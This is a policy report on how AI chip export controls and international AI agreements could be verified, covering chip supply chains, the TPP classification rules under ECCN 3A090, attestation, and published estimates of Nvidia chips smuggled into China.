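# Technical expertise for verifying AI chip export controls and international AI agreements

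## What has to be verified, and what must a verifier know first?

AI chips are processors built for the calculations that AI systems perform. Developers of the most capable systems connect tens of thousands of them, and governments now treat them as a strategic good. In August 2022 the United States announced restrictions on exporting the most powerful ones to China and Russia, and it has widened and revised the rules several times since. Nvidia, the leading seller, gives its account of this history in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Some researchers and campaign groups want states to go further and agree to limit AI development itself. Neither policy works unless somebody can check facts about hardware. This checking is usually called verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines broadly as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

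Verifiers can look to chips for answers about software because the software itself is harder to check. The Board points out that researchers cannot yet read the inner workings of an advanced model reliably enough to prove anything about them to an outsider, and that anyone can copy data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make them. Inspectors can measure what chips do, and large collections of them are easier to monitor than code. The biggest training runs also need a great many chips, since by the Board's figure the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

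The weak point in this reasoning is that computing power only approximates what a model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and it wants states to be ready to halt AI development. Yet even its *Summary* of verification research calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and MIRI expects better algorithms to force states to redefine which chips count.

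### One chip from design to data center

Rubin, Nvidia's current data-center chip, is a good example. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor that performs many simple calculations at once and was first made for video games. Nvidia designs the chip and writes much of the software for it, but contracts out the manufacturing.

A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Workers then cut each wafer into pieces called dies. Nvidia names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as its foundries. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), estimated that HBM's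 share of component cost for the four leading US designers rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

Advanced packaging joins the processor die to the memory stacks. TSMC's process, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. The dies and memory stacks come from separate factories, and only after packaging is there a finished AI chip that someone can number and count. Few companies supply these steps, which also gives outsiders a way to estimate total production.

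Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products. Many of Nvidia's direct buyers are intermediaries: server brands, the manufacturers that build servers for them, system integrators and distributors. Supermicro, one such server maker, began shipping racks of Rubin chips in September 2026, the Russian trade outlet ServerNews reported in *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). A month earlier, Microsoft's chief executive posted photographs of a rack arriving at one of the company's data centers. The rack weighed about 1.8 tonnes and needed special transport, ServerNews reported in *Фото дня* (2026).

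Intermediaries make it hard for a verifier to trace who ends up with a chip. A seller's records reliably identify the first buyer, but the first buyer is often not the one who uses the chip. By Nvidia's own estimate, given under *Segment Information* in its accounts for fiscal 2026, 76% of its data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came ultimately from end customers in the United States and Europe.

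Some chips pass through fewer companies. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom's help, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Amazon's with partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI attributes these chips to Google and Amazon because they also run them in their own data centers.

Each step produces records, and the right-hand column below lists those that each kind of business would normally need to keep. A government's access to them depends on the law where the firm is based and on the firm's willingness to help.

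| Step | Who does it for an Nvidia chip | Records the work normally creates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Specifications; certificates for each chip's secret key |
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung | Wafers made for each customer; share of dies that work |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks sold to each customer |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished packages |
| Assembly and testing | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet | Serial numbers matched to boards and racks |
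| Sale | Server makers, integrators, distributors | Invoices, shipping papers, the declared end user |
| Operation | Cloud companies and other owners | Inventories, repair requests, power and network logs |

The seller can also get some evidence of a chip's location after the sale. Nvidia runs an online service that checks whether a chip is genuine. Under the terms of the service's development version, Nvidia collects the customer's IP address and identifying information about the GPU. An IP address is weak evidence of location, because a user can route traffic through another country, but it is still more evidence than a shipping invoice provides.

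### What one server does, costs and draws

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in a cabinet-sized server, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Four of its properties come up in almost every verification proposal.

Processing speed is the number of calculations a chip can do each second, and it depends on how precise the numbers are. For training, Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 35 quadrillion operations per second with four-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion with eight-bit and 4 quadrillion with sixteen-bit. A chip therefore has several correct speeds, and anyone who writes a rule about speed has to choose which one to use.

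Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can fetch data from memory. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second, fast enough to read its entire memory about 67 times a second. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chips have to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed and leaves the arithmetic units idle between reads.

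Interconnect means the links between chips. Inside the rack, each GPU has about 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth to its neighbors, and the rack's 72 GPUs can work as one very large GPU. Each GPU has 0.45 terabytes per second to the network outside the rack, roughly a seventh as much.

A cluster is a group of servers networked to work on the same job. Nvidia sells a 40-rack configuration with 1,152 Rubin GPUs as a single system, and its annual report describes connecting hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company now designs for the whole data center, which it treats as the unit of compute in its technical account of the platform (Nvidia, 2026). Export rules that classify chips individually therefore apply to a component of the system that runs the job.

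Clusters do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model, which first learns from a large body of data and is then refined with further examples and feedback. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The distinction matters because a treaty might ban large training runs but allow inference, and most chips that can do one can do the other. MIRI notes that a determined state might be able to train models even on the new chips specialized for inference, though probably inefficiently.

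Morgan Stanley estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs a large cloud company about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous generation, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The bank estimates that each GPU costs $55,000, so the rack's 72 GPUs account for about half of its cost.

The rack's maximum power rating is 227 kilowatts. Nvidia is helping to build a cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs in Japan. If the cluster used these racks at these figures, it would fill about 380 of them, cost about $3 billion and need about 87 megawatts of power capacity before cooling, making it too large to hide in an office basement.

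Power gives only a rough estimate of chip numbers, though. Nvidia warns that the rating is a planning figure and does not predict what a rack will draw. At 227 kilowatts a rack, 100 megawatts would run about 32,000 GPUs, with nothing left for cooling. Yet Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000, because racks rarely all peak at once and Nvidia's software shifts power between them. An analyst who knew the site's exact electricity supply could still misjudge the number of chips by about a quarter.

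### Keys, signatures and attestation

Several proposals rely on evidence from the chip itself, and all of them use digital signatures. A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps one key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone who has the other, public key can check that the secret key's holder signed a message and that nobody has changed it since, but cannot forge a signature. Attestation lets a device sign messages in this way. Nvidia burns a secret key into each of its recent data-center GPUs during manufacture, and says the key is never exposed to software or to the host computer. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key, as Edgeless Systems explains in *Nvidia Hopper H100*. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and the chip returns a signed report on the software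 that controls it. Nvidia's service then compares the report with stored reference values and sends back a signed result, as Nvidia describes in its *Architecture Overview*. A good result means that the chip is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. It does not give the chip's location, and it is reliable only while the key stays secret. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips.

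### Two tasks with different adversaries

Enforcing export rules is a narrower task than verifying an international agreement. One government, acting in the US through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wants to know whether legally exported chips have gone to a place or user its rules forbid. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) sorts the available checks into those that cover the chips' location, the legitimacy of whoever buys or uses them, and the purpose of the computing. BIS could do the checking itself or require the exporter to do it as a condition of sale. Avellar also discusses independent auditors accredited by BIS, a system that does not yet exist. In all three arrangements, the verifier can rely on the company that designed the chip, because the suspects are buyers, resellers and shell companies.

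An agreement between rival states removes that support. Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the verifier may trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer of the chips, especially between the United States and China. A Chinese inspector has little reason to accept a certificate that ultimately relies on an American company. An American inspector would not trust what a Huawei chip reports either, and an agreement would have to cover Huawei chips even though no US exporter ever sold them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that several states would have to audit the hardware and software together before anyone could be confident that there were no back doors. The inspected state would also worry that checks on what a data center computes could expose model weights or military work.

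Verifying a treaty also means facing a stronger adversary than enforcing export controls does. A smuggler has to get past customs officers and a compliance department, whereas a state that wants to cheat can assign its chip engineers and intelligence services to defeating verification. MIRI says that some tools designed for treaties would be overkill for domestic regulators, because companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law.

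Avellar thinks export controls help prepare for an international agreement because they are a chance to test the instruments on a smaller problem while getting some immediate use from them. That seems right for inspection routines, chip registries and location checks, where practice will reveal mistakes whoever the adversary is. It is less true of anything that depends on trusting Nvidia's keys. An agreement could provide consent, which export enforcement usually lacks because a foreign buyer of smuggled chips will not cooperate with inspectors. States that have signed can let inspectors into data centers and factories. They could even move their chips into fewer places to make inspection easier, as Scher and Thiergart recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

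### Finding out and acting

Avellar defines verification of export controls as obtaining information that determines with high confidence whether somebody has violated them. Enforcement is the government's response, which can be an investigation, denial of the next license, a fine or a prosecution. If a location check reveals that a thousand chips have left the country named on the license, verification has succeeded, even though the check does not recover the chips.

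The timing of an inspection limits what it can verify. In February 2026 the US government granted Nvidia a license to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, provided that the chips first went through an inspection in the United States. Nvidia had made no sales under the license when it filed its annual report that month. Inspectors at that stage can identify and count the chips but cannot establish what happens to them six months later, so any condition on later use would need another check and some way to respond if the customer failed it.

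The separation also affects how good a check has to be. A government that intends to prosecute needs evidence that will stand up in court. One that only wants to decide where to send its few inspectors can use a much noisier signal. Avellar suggests using cheap remote checks for this, to trigger visits when something looks wrong. She also argues that a check people can evade may still be worth having if evasion costs enough. Between states there is usually no court, and the response to a violation is political. False alarms are then more dangerous, because an accusation based on weak evidence could end the agreement.

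### Four questions

Verifying export controls and verifying international AI agreements both mean answering four questions about hardware: what is the chip, where is it, what is it computing, and what is hidden? MIRI adds the aim of testing what the resulting AI models can do, which requires expertise in models more than in chips.

Identifying a chip takes knowledge of processor design, memory and packaging. US rules for China use processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth as criteria, and interpreting the figures on a data sheet takes expertise. For example, Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion four-bit operations per second for inference on a Rubin GPU and 35 quadrillion for training. The higher figure is "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, while the lower "dense" figure doesn't. An official who compared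 one company's sparse figure with another's dense figure would misjudge the chips' relative performance. Identifying a chip by physical inspection is a separate skill, which verifiers need because labels and customs forms can be false.

Inspectors can verify a chip's location by visiting the building and reading serial numbers, which takes little engineering expertise beyond the ability to spot tampering. Verifying location remotely requires network engineers who understand how long signals take to travel, and hardware security specialists who can judge whether the chip's key is safe. The verifier must also establish who holds the chip, which investigators do using company registers and ownership records. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction, so a chip may be at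 its licensed location while a customer elsewhere uses it.

Judging what chips compute requires people who have run large AI systems, along with specialists in networking and power measurement. They would usually study a group of chips, since a large training run is spread over thousands of them. Such runs need heavy communication between chips, which is one of the signs an outside observer can look for. Baker and colleagues compare security features on the chip with instruments outside it. The security features could give direct evidence about the chip's code and data, but they have a mixed record at best. Outside instruments don't depend on those features, but verifiers must infer the work from external measurements, which leaves more room for error and evasion. A cheater can also change the pattern being measured, for instance by splitting one training run among many small sites.

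Searching for hidden chips requires different experts, because the other three questions all start from a chip the verifier already knows about. Even a perfect location system will never query an unregistered chip. Scher and Thiergart would therefore begin at the factories, by registering the main production sites, tracking output and placing continuous monitoring inside, and they would use national intelligence services to look for undeclared data centers. This work needs semiconductor process engineers who can work out how many good chips a factory could have made from its wafers and machines, and power engineers and imagery analysts who can tell an AI data center from an ordinary warehouse. These experts can put an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, though they cannot prove that none are. The better they understand how the factories run, the tighter that limit can be.

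## How do engineers decide whether a chip is controlled?

The US government keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. The exporter usually makes the first decision. Exporters can find a likely number with BIS's online search tool, the *Interactive Commerce Control List*, but must then check the product against the technical limits in that entry. If they are still unsure, they can ask BIS for a formal classification.

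An ECCN determines which license rules apply to a chip but does not itself forbid a sale. Whether the exporter needs a license also depends on the destination, customer and use. Later checks depend on a correct classification, because a location check attached to an export license will not cover a chip whose seller concluded that it needed no license.

### Scoring a chip

The main score is total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula appears in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulation:

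TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can do each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third number to the product. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied.

Data sheets normally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations already, so an engineer can calculate the score by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the stricter of the entry's two paragraphs on processors.

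Nvidia's training figures for Rubin give these scores:

| Number format | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| Eight-bit | 17,500 | 8 | 140,000 |
| Sixteen-bit | 4,000 | 16 | 64,000 |

A chip's TPP is its highest score, so Rubin's is 140,000, about 29 times the threshold. A maker therefore can't get a chip under the threshold by cutting its sixteen-bit speed if its eight-bit speed stays high.

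The score is easy to miscalculate. Nvidia's sparse figure for Rubin would give 200,000, but the regulation requires the dense figure. An engineer who used the dense figure but applied the formula's factor of 2 a second time would get 280,000. Neither mistake changes Rubin's classification, but such mistakes matter for chips near the limit. If a chip's true score were 3,400 and its sparse figure exceeded its dense figure by the same proportion as Rubin's, using the sparse figure would put it just over the limit of 4,800.

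The TPP of the H100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, can be checked against a newer rule that sets a limit of 12 million TPP for some data centers. TechCrunch calculated that this limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, or 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Only 86 Rubin GPUs, slightly more than one 72-GPU rack, would exceed the same limit.

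TPP is a theoretical maximum. Engineers calculate it from the highest speed the manufacturer claims, ignoring the time a chip spends waiting for data from memory. The score is therefore quick to work out and hard to dispute, provided the manufacturer reports its figures honestly.

### Why the size of the silicon counts

For chips with a TPP below 4,800, classification also depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. A limit on TPP alone would let a company sell the same technology as several smaller chips, which the buyer could connect. Performance density is used to identify small chips that do a lot of arithmetic for their size.

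The thresholds below come from the regulation as it stood in August 2026. BIS changed other parts of the entry in November, but National Law Review's summary, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), mentions no change to these thresholds.

| TPP | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
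| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| All other combinations | | Neither |

Suppose a data-center chip performs 250 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. If its silicon covers 300 square millimeters, its density (TPP divided by area) is 6.7 and it falls under 3A090.a. An equally fast chip covering 500 square millimeters has a density of 4 and falls under 3A090.b. At 700 square millimeters, the density is 2.9 and neither paragraph applies.

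Engineers count only logic dies made with non-planar transistors toward the area. These transistors rise from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it, and are typical of advanced manufacturing processes. HBM stacks don't count because they are memory. Dies made with older, planar processes don't count either, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a cheap one.

Many AI chips combine several dies in one package, and engineers have to add up the TPP of all the processing units. For example, suppose two dies each have a TPP of 1,200 and an area of 300 square millimeters. A chip with only one of them would be below every TPP threshold. A chip with both has a TPP of 2,400 and the same performance density of 4, so it falls under 3A090.b. Someone who examined only one die before packaging could therefore misclassify the finished chip even if their calculations were correct.

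Whether a chip is controlled also depends on its purpose. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS added this exemption so that its limits would not cover more and more consumer chips as those chips improved. Engineers can calculate TPP, but to judge a chip's purpose they also have to look at how the company markets it.

### From the chip to the server

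A server falls under 4A090.a if any chip inside it meets the limits of 3A090.a, according to the wording given in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). In comments on BIS's first rule, a company asked the agency to exempt civilian computers that contained only one such chip. BIS refused, explaining in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that exporters could then have avoided the chip rule by putting chips into computers before shipping them.

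The chips' scores are not added together for this purpose. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs gets the same classification as a server with one, while a computer full of chips just below the limits is outside 4A090 however many it holds. (A separate and older entry, 4A003, does measure the combined performance of a computer's processors.)

4A090 also covers only general-purpose computers. BIS does not count routers, network security appliances or DNA sequencers as general-purpose computers, whatever chips they contain. Some products with controlled chips belong under other ECCNs, for example because they encrypt data, and BIS has added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine of those entries to identify such products. Exporters must put the relevant code on the commercial invoice, so that a foreign buyer who resells the hardware knows that US rules cover it.

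### How the test changed

BIS issued its first AI chip rule in October 2022. The rule used two measures. The first was operations per second multiplied by bit length, with the same threshold of 4,800. The second was the rate at which data moves in and out of the chip, which matters because large training runs depend heavily on communication between chips.

BIS relied on semiconductor experts at the Department of Energy, specialists in other agencies and companies, and an advisory committee of industry and government representatives to draft its rules. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes this process in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024). Even so, the first rule didn't define the basic term "operation". Commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either, so two engineers could have scored the same chip differently. Another commenter asked how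 to score a programmable chip, which has no fixed calculating ability until the customer configures it.

BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide but decided, with its advisory committee, to simplify the rule. The result was TPP, which specifies how to treat multiply-accumulates, number formats and sparse figures. Developing it required people who know how chip companies write data sheets, and many of them work for companies whose products BIS would measure.

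The 2023 revision also replaced interconnect speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS said that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Slowing a chip's links leaves its arithmetic units intact, and a buyer may be able to work around the slower links with better software or by dividing the job differently. In its explanation of the change, BIS mistakenly told one commenter that it had kept the interconnect speed measure, which the revised thresholds do not include.

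BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), issued that December, extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes this as a way to close potential loopholes. Without such a control, a company that could make its own processors could buy the memory separately and package the two together. Entry 3A090.c covers HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its package or stack. For a 100-square-millimeter stack, the limit is 200 gigabytes per second.

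The definition depends on this ratio and applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard, so renaming the product or slightly changing its design wouldn't exempt it. The definition excludes memory already packaged with a processor if the product's main function is processing. Engineers classify that product by its processor.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

In January 2026, BIS also began using memory bandwidth to decide which chips China might be allowed to buy. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licenses for these sales, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP is about 16,000. Rubin's TPP is nearly seven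 times the limit, and its memory bandwidth is about three times the limit.

If the rules had limited only arithmetic, a company could have sold chips with modest TPP and very fast memory, which would be well suited to inference.

BIS also had to stop designers from moving bandwidth between categories. Some chips reach memory through the same links that connect them to other chips, so a company might try to leave that traffic out of both the memory and interconnect totals. The definition requires the company to include in the memory total any bandwidth to memory that it does not report as interconnect. The people who drafted this rule understood how a designer could rearrange a chip's wiring to get around the definition.

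Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory packaged with the processor, and peak power consumption, although none of these has a limit of its own. They must also explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' technical capabilities. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the deal and enough expertise to check TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The rule does not name power consumption among the figures the laboratory must confirm. The laboratory may test a representative sample if it chooses the sample itself.

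This test is stricter than ordinary classification, which can rest entirely on the manufacturer's claims. Running calculations on a chip measures its speed as delivered, but can miss disabled processing units that someone could switch on again. It also does not reveal the chip's performance density. To check that figure independently, engineers would have to open the package, count and measure the dies, and determine what kind of transistors they contain. Physical examination can show what a chip is, but not who ordered it or who was meant to use it.

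### What a foundry can know

A foundry has to judge whether chips designed by other companies are controlled. US rules can bind foundries abroad because they cover some foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The foundry may never see a chip's data sheet, and a dishonest customer could supply a false one. The law firm WSGR reports that foundries and packaging companies have had difficulty judging the performance and final use of their customers' chips.

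A company barred from buying advanced chips may order them through another firm that poses as an ordinary designer. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a process in the 16/14-nanometer class or better, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-center chip under 3A090.a. A foundry can accept the customer's own data sheet to rebut this presumption only if BIS recognizes the customer as an approved or authorized designer.

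The 2025 rule also let foundries rebut the presumption by counting transistors. The foundry or approved packaging company that packaged the chip can attest that it has fewer than 30 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text as of August 2026 gave no figure for 2028.) The limit is higher for these chips because powerful AI chips depend closely on fast memory.

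A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count without understanding the design. It multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process could fit 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters would have at most 25 billion transistors and would pass. Real designs never fill the whole die, so the estimate is too high, and a chip that passes is certain to be under the limit.

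A die of 400 square millimeters would have an estimated 40 billion transistors, and the foundry would need a more accurate count. It can get one by running standard design-checking software on the layout file, which describes the shapes to be printed on the silicon. The foundry already has this file because it needs it to make the chip.

Transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. Designers can use transistors for arithmetic, on-chip memory or communication, so two chips with the same count may have very different TPPs. Some large non-AI chips will exceed 30 billion transistors, and their makers then have to use another route. A count for a single die can also mislead, because a customer might have several dies packaged together elsewhere. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each would be under the limit separately but over it when packaged together. The limit therefore applies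 to the final package, and the rule gives packaging companies a role in enforcing it.

BIS has since put less weight on the engineering and more on the customer's identity. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, closed the transistor-counting routes to designers if they or their ultimate parent company are in certain countries. These include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

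As a result, two identical small chips can get different treatment because different companies designed them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a foundry also has to check where a designer is located and where its ultimate parent is based. This is a job for corporate investigators more than chip engineers.

Some legitimate designers cannot count as authorized because of where they are headquartered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in countries on two BIS lists are eligible, and that Israel is on neither list. Israeli designers of advanced chips therefore need individual approval from BIS. Authorized status is also meant to be temporary. BIS (2026) requires designers to apply for approval by December 31, 2026, after which applicants can count as authorized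 for only 180 days.

### Does a number invite redesign?

When a threshold is published, chip designers know exactly what limit to stay under. BIS revised its thresholds in 2023 because it found that chips below the first limits were still useful for training. Until each revision takes effect, companies can sell whatever the old limits allow.

The current thresholds make redesign more expensive. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside 3A090 only if it has at least about 750 square millimeters of advanced silicon. With a TPP just under 4,800, it would need about 3,000 square millimeters. Doubling the performance therefore takes four times the silicon, which makes each chip much more expensive than its speed would justify.

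BIS can also watch the range where redesigned chips are likely to appear. In 2023 it created a license exception for many of the chips in 3A090.b. To use it for sales to China, exporters had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer, so that officials could assess each chip before it shipped. GAO reported that BIS had received 66 applications by late 2024.

The January 2026 terms deal with redesign differently. Total exports of a chip to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a company cannot qualify by designing a new chip to score 20,999.

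The thresholds leave a gap for less powerful chips, which a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 1,599 falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b however efficient its silicon is, and since 2023 those paragraphs have set no limit on the speed of its links. On paper, ten such chips would match the arithmetic throughput of one H100. To replace 10,000 H100s, a buyer would need 100,000 of them and many more boards, cables and switches, and would lose some performance to the extra communication. A government determined to build a large cluster might accept these drawbacks.

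Replacing the numbers with a general standard, such as whether a chip is useful for advanced AI, would leave designers no exact threshold to stay under, but every exporter and foundry would have to guess which chips are controlled. The confusion over the word "operation" in 2022 suggests that this could cause serious problems. It would be better to use quantities that a designer cannot reduce without making the chip less useful, and to revise them as designs change. BIS told GAO that it plans to publish updates as needed to keep up with the technology. To do that, it will need people who can recognize a workaround from a chip's specifications before many of the chips have been sold.

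## How are controlled chips diverted, and what evidence reveals it?

A chip that is correctly classified and legally sold can still reach a buyer the rules exclude. Export officials call this diversion. Most of the public evidence concerns Nvidia chips going to China. It comes from prosecutors, journalists, analysts of trade records and one network security company.

### The main routes

The simplest method is transshipment, in which a seller exports the chips to a country where the sale is lawful and somebody there sends them on. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi wrote the report for C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks.

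Smugglers usually need a front company to pose as the end user. The front can be American, since a sale inside the United States needs no export license. The Wire China describes a buyer who agreed to purchase over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo says he falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part. A company that has already passed a seller's checks is even more useful to smugglers. Nine people face charges in Taiwan over an alleged scheme to export Nvidia's B300 chips to China using a server trader with approved-buyer status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

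Chinese universities and research institutions also buy restricted chips. Kondi found that they acquired at least 56, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers bundled the chips into much larger contracts and sold them through uncredentialed companies. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. Selling these chips is legal inside China (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026), which may be why some of the purchases appear in official records.

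A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which requires no smuggling. Until November 2026, it was unclear whether US rules forbade this.

### How many chips have reached China?

Analysts often count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing its peak eight-bit speed by the H100's.

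Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch estimated the trade from both ends.

On the export side, Epoch added up public allegations of diversion, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, most likely around 25%, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If 150,000 H100-equivalents were left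 after the reductions, a detection rate of 10% would imply that smugglers had moved 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would imply about 190,000.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It took these ranges from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have, and more than one dealer can advertise the same chips.

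The export side gave a median of about 530,000 and the Chinese side about 700,000. The medians are close, but this is only limited reassurance because each range spans roughly a factor of nine or ten and several cases appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch then averaged the simulated results, which made the combined range narrower than either. Averaging makes most sense if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share some sources.

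Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cites a figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Two published estimates are close to that number but use different units. ChinaTalk's is 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's is 466,000 physical chips. Epoch compared the main estimates as follows, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
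|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk based its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch used CNAS's method for the Chinese side, so the three estimates are not independent.

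Nvidia says that smuggling is a "nonfactor". A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent, without saying of what. Nvidia may have meant the chips in service in approved countries, which it puts at tens of millions. Half a percent of 20 million would be 100,000 chips, which isn't far below the 157,000 in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and it leaves out cases that never reached a court. Nvidia also called the diverted chips a drop in the bucket compared with China's domestic computing power. That claim is harder to defend, because by Epoch's count the publicly alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself.

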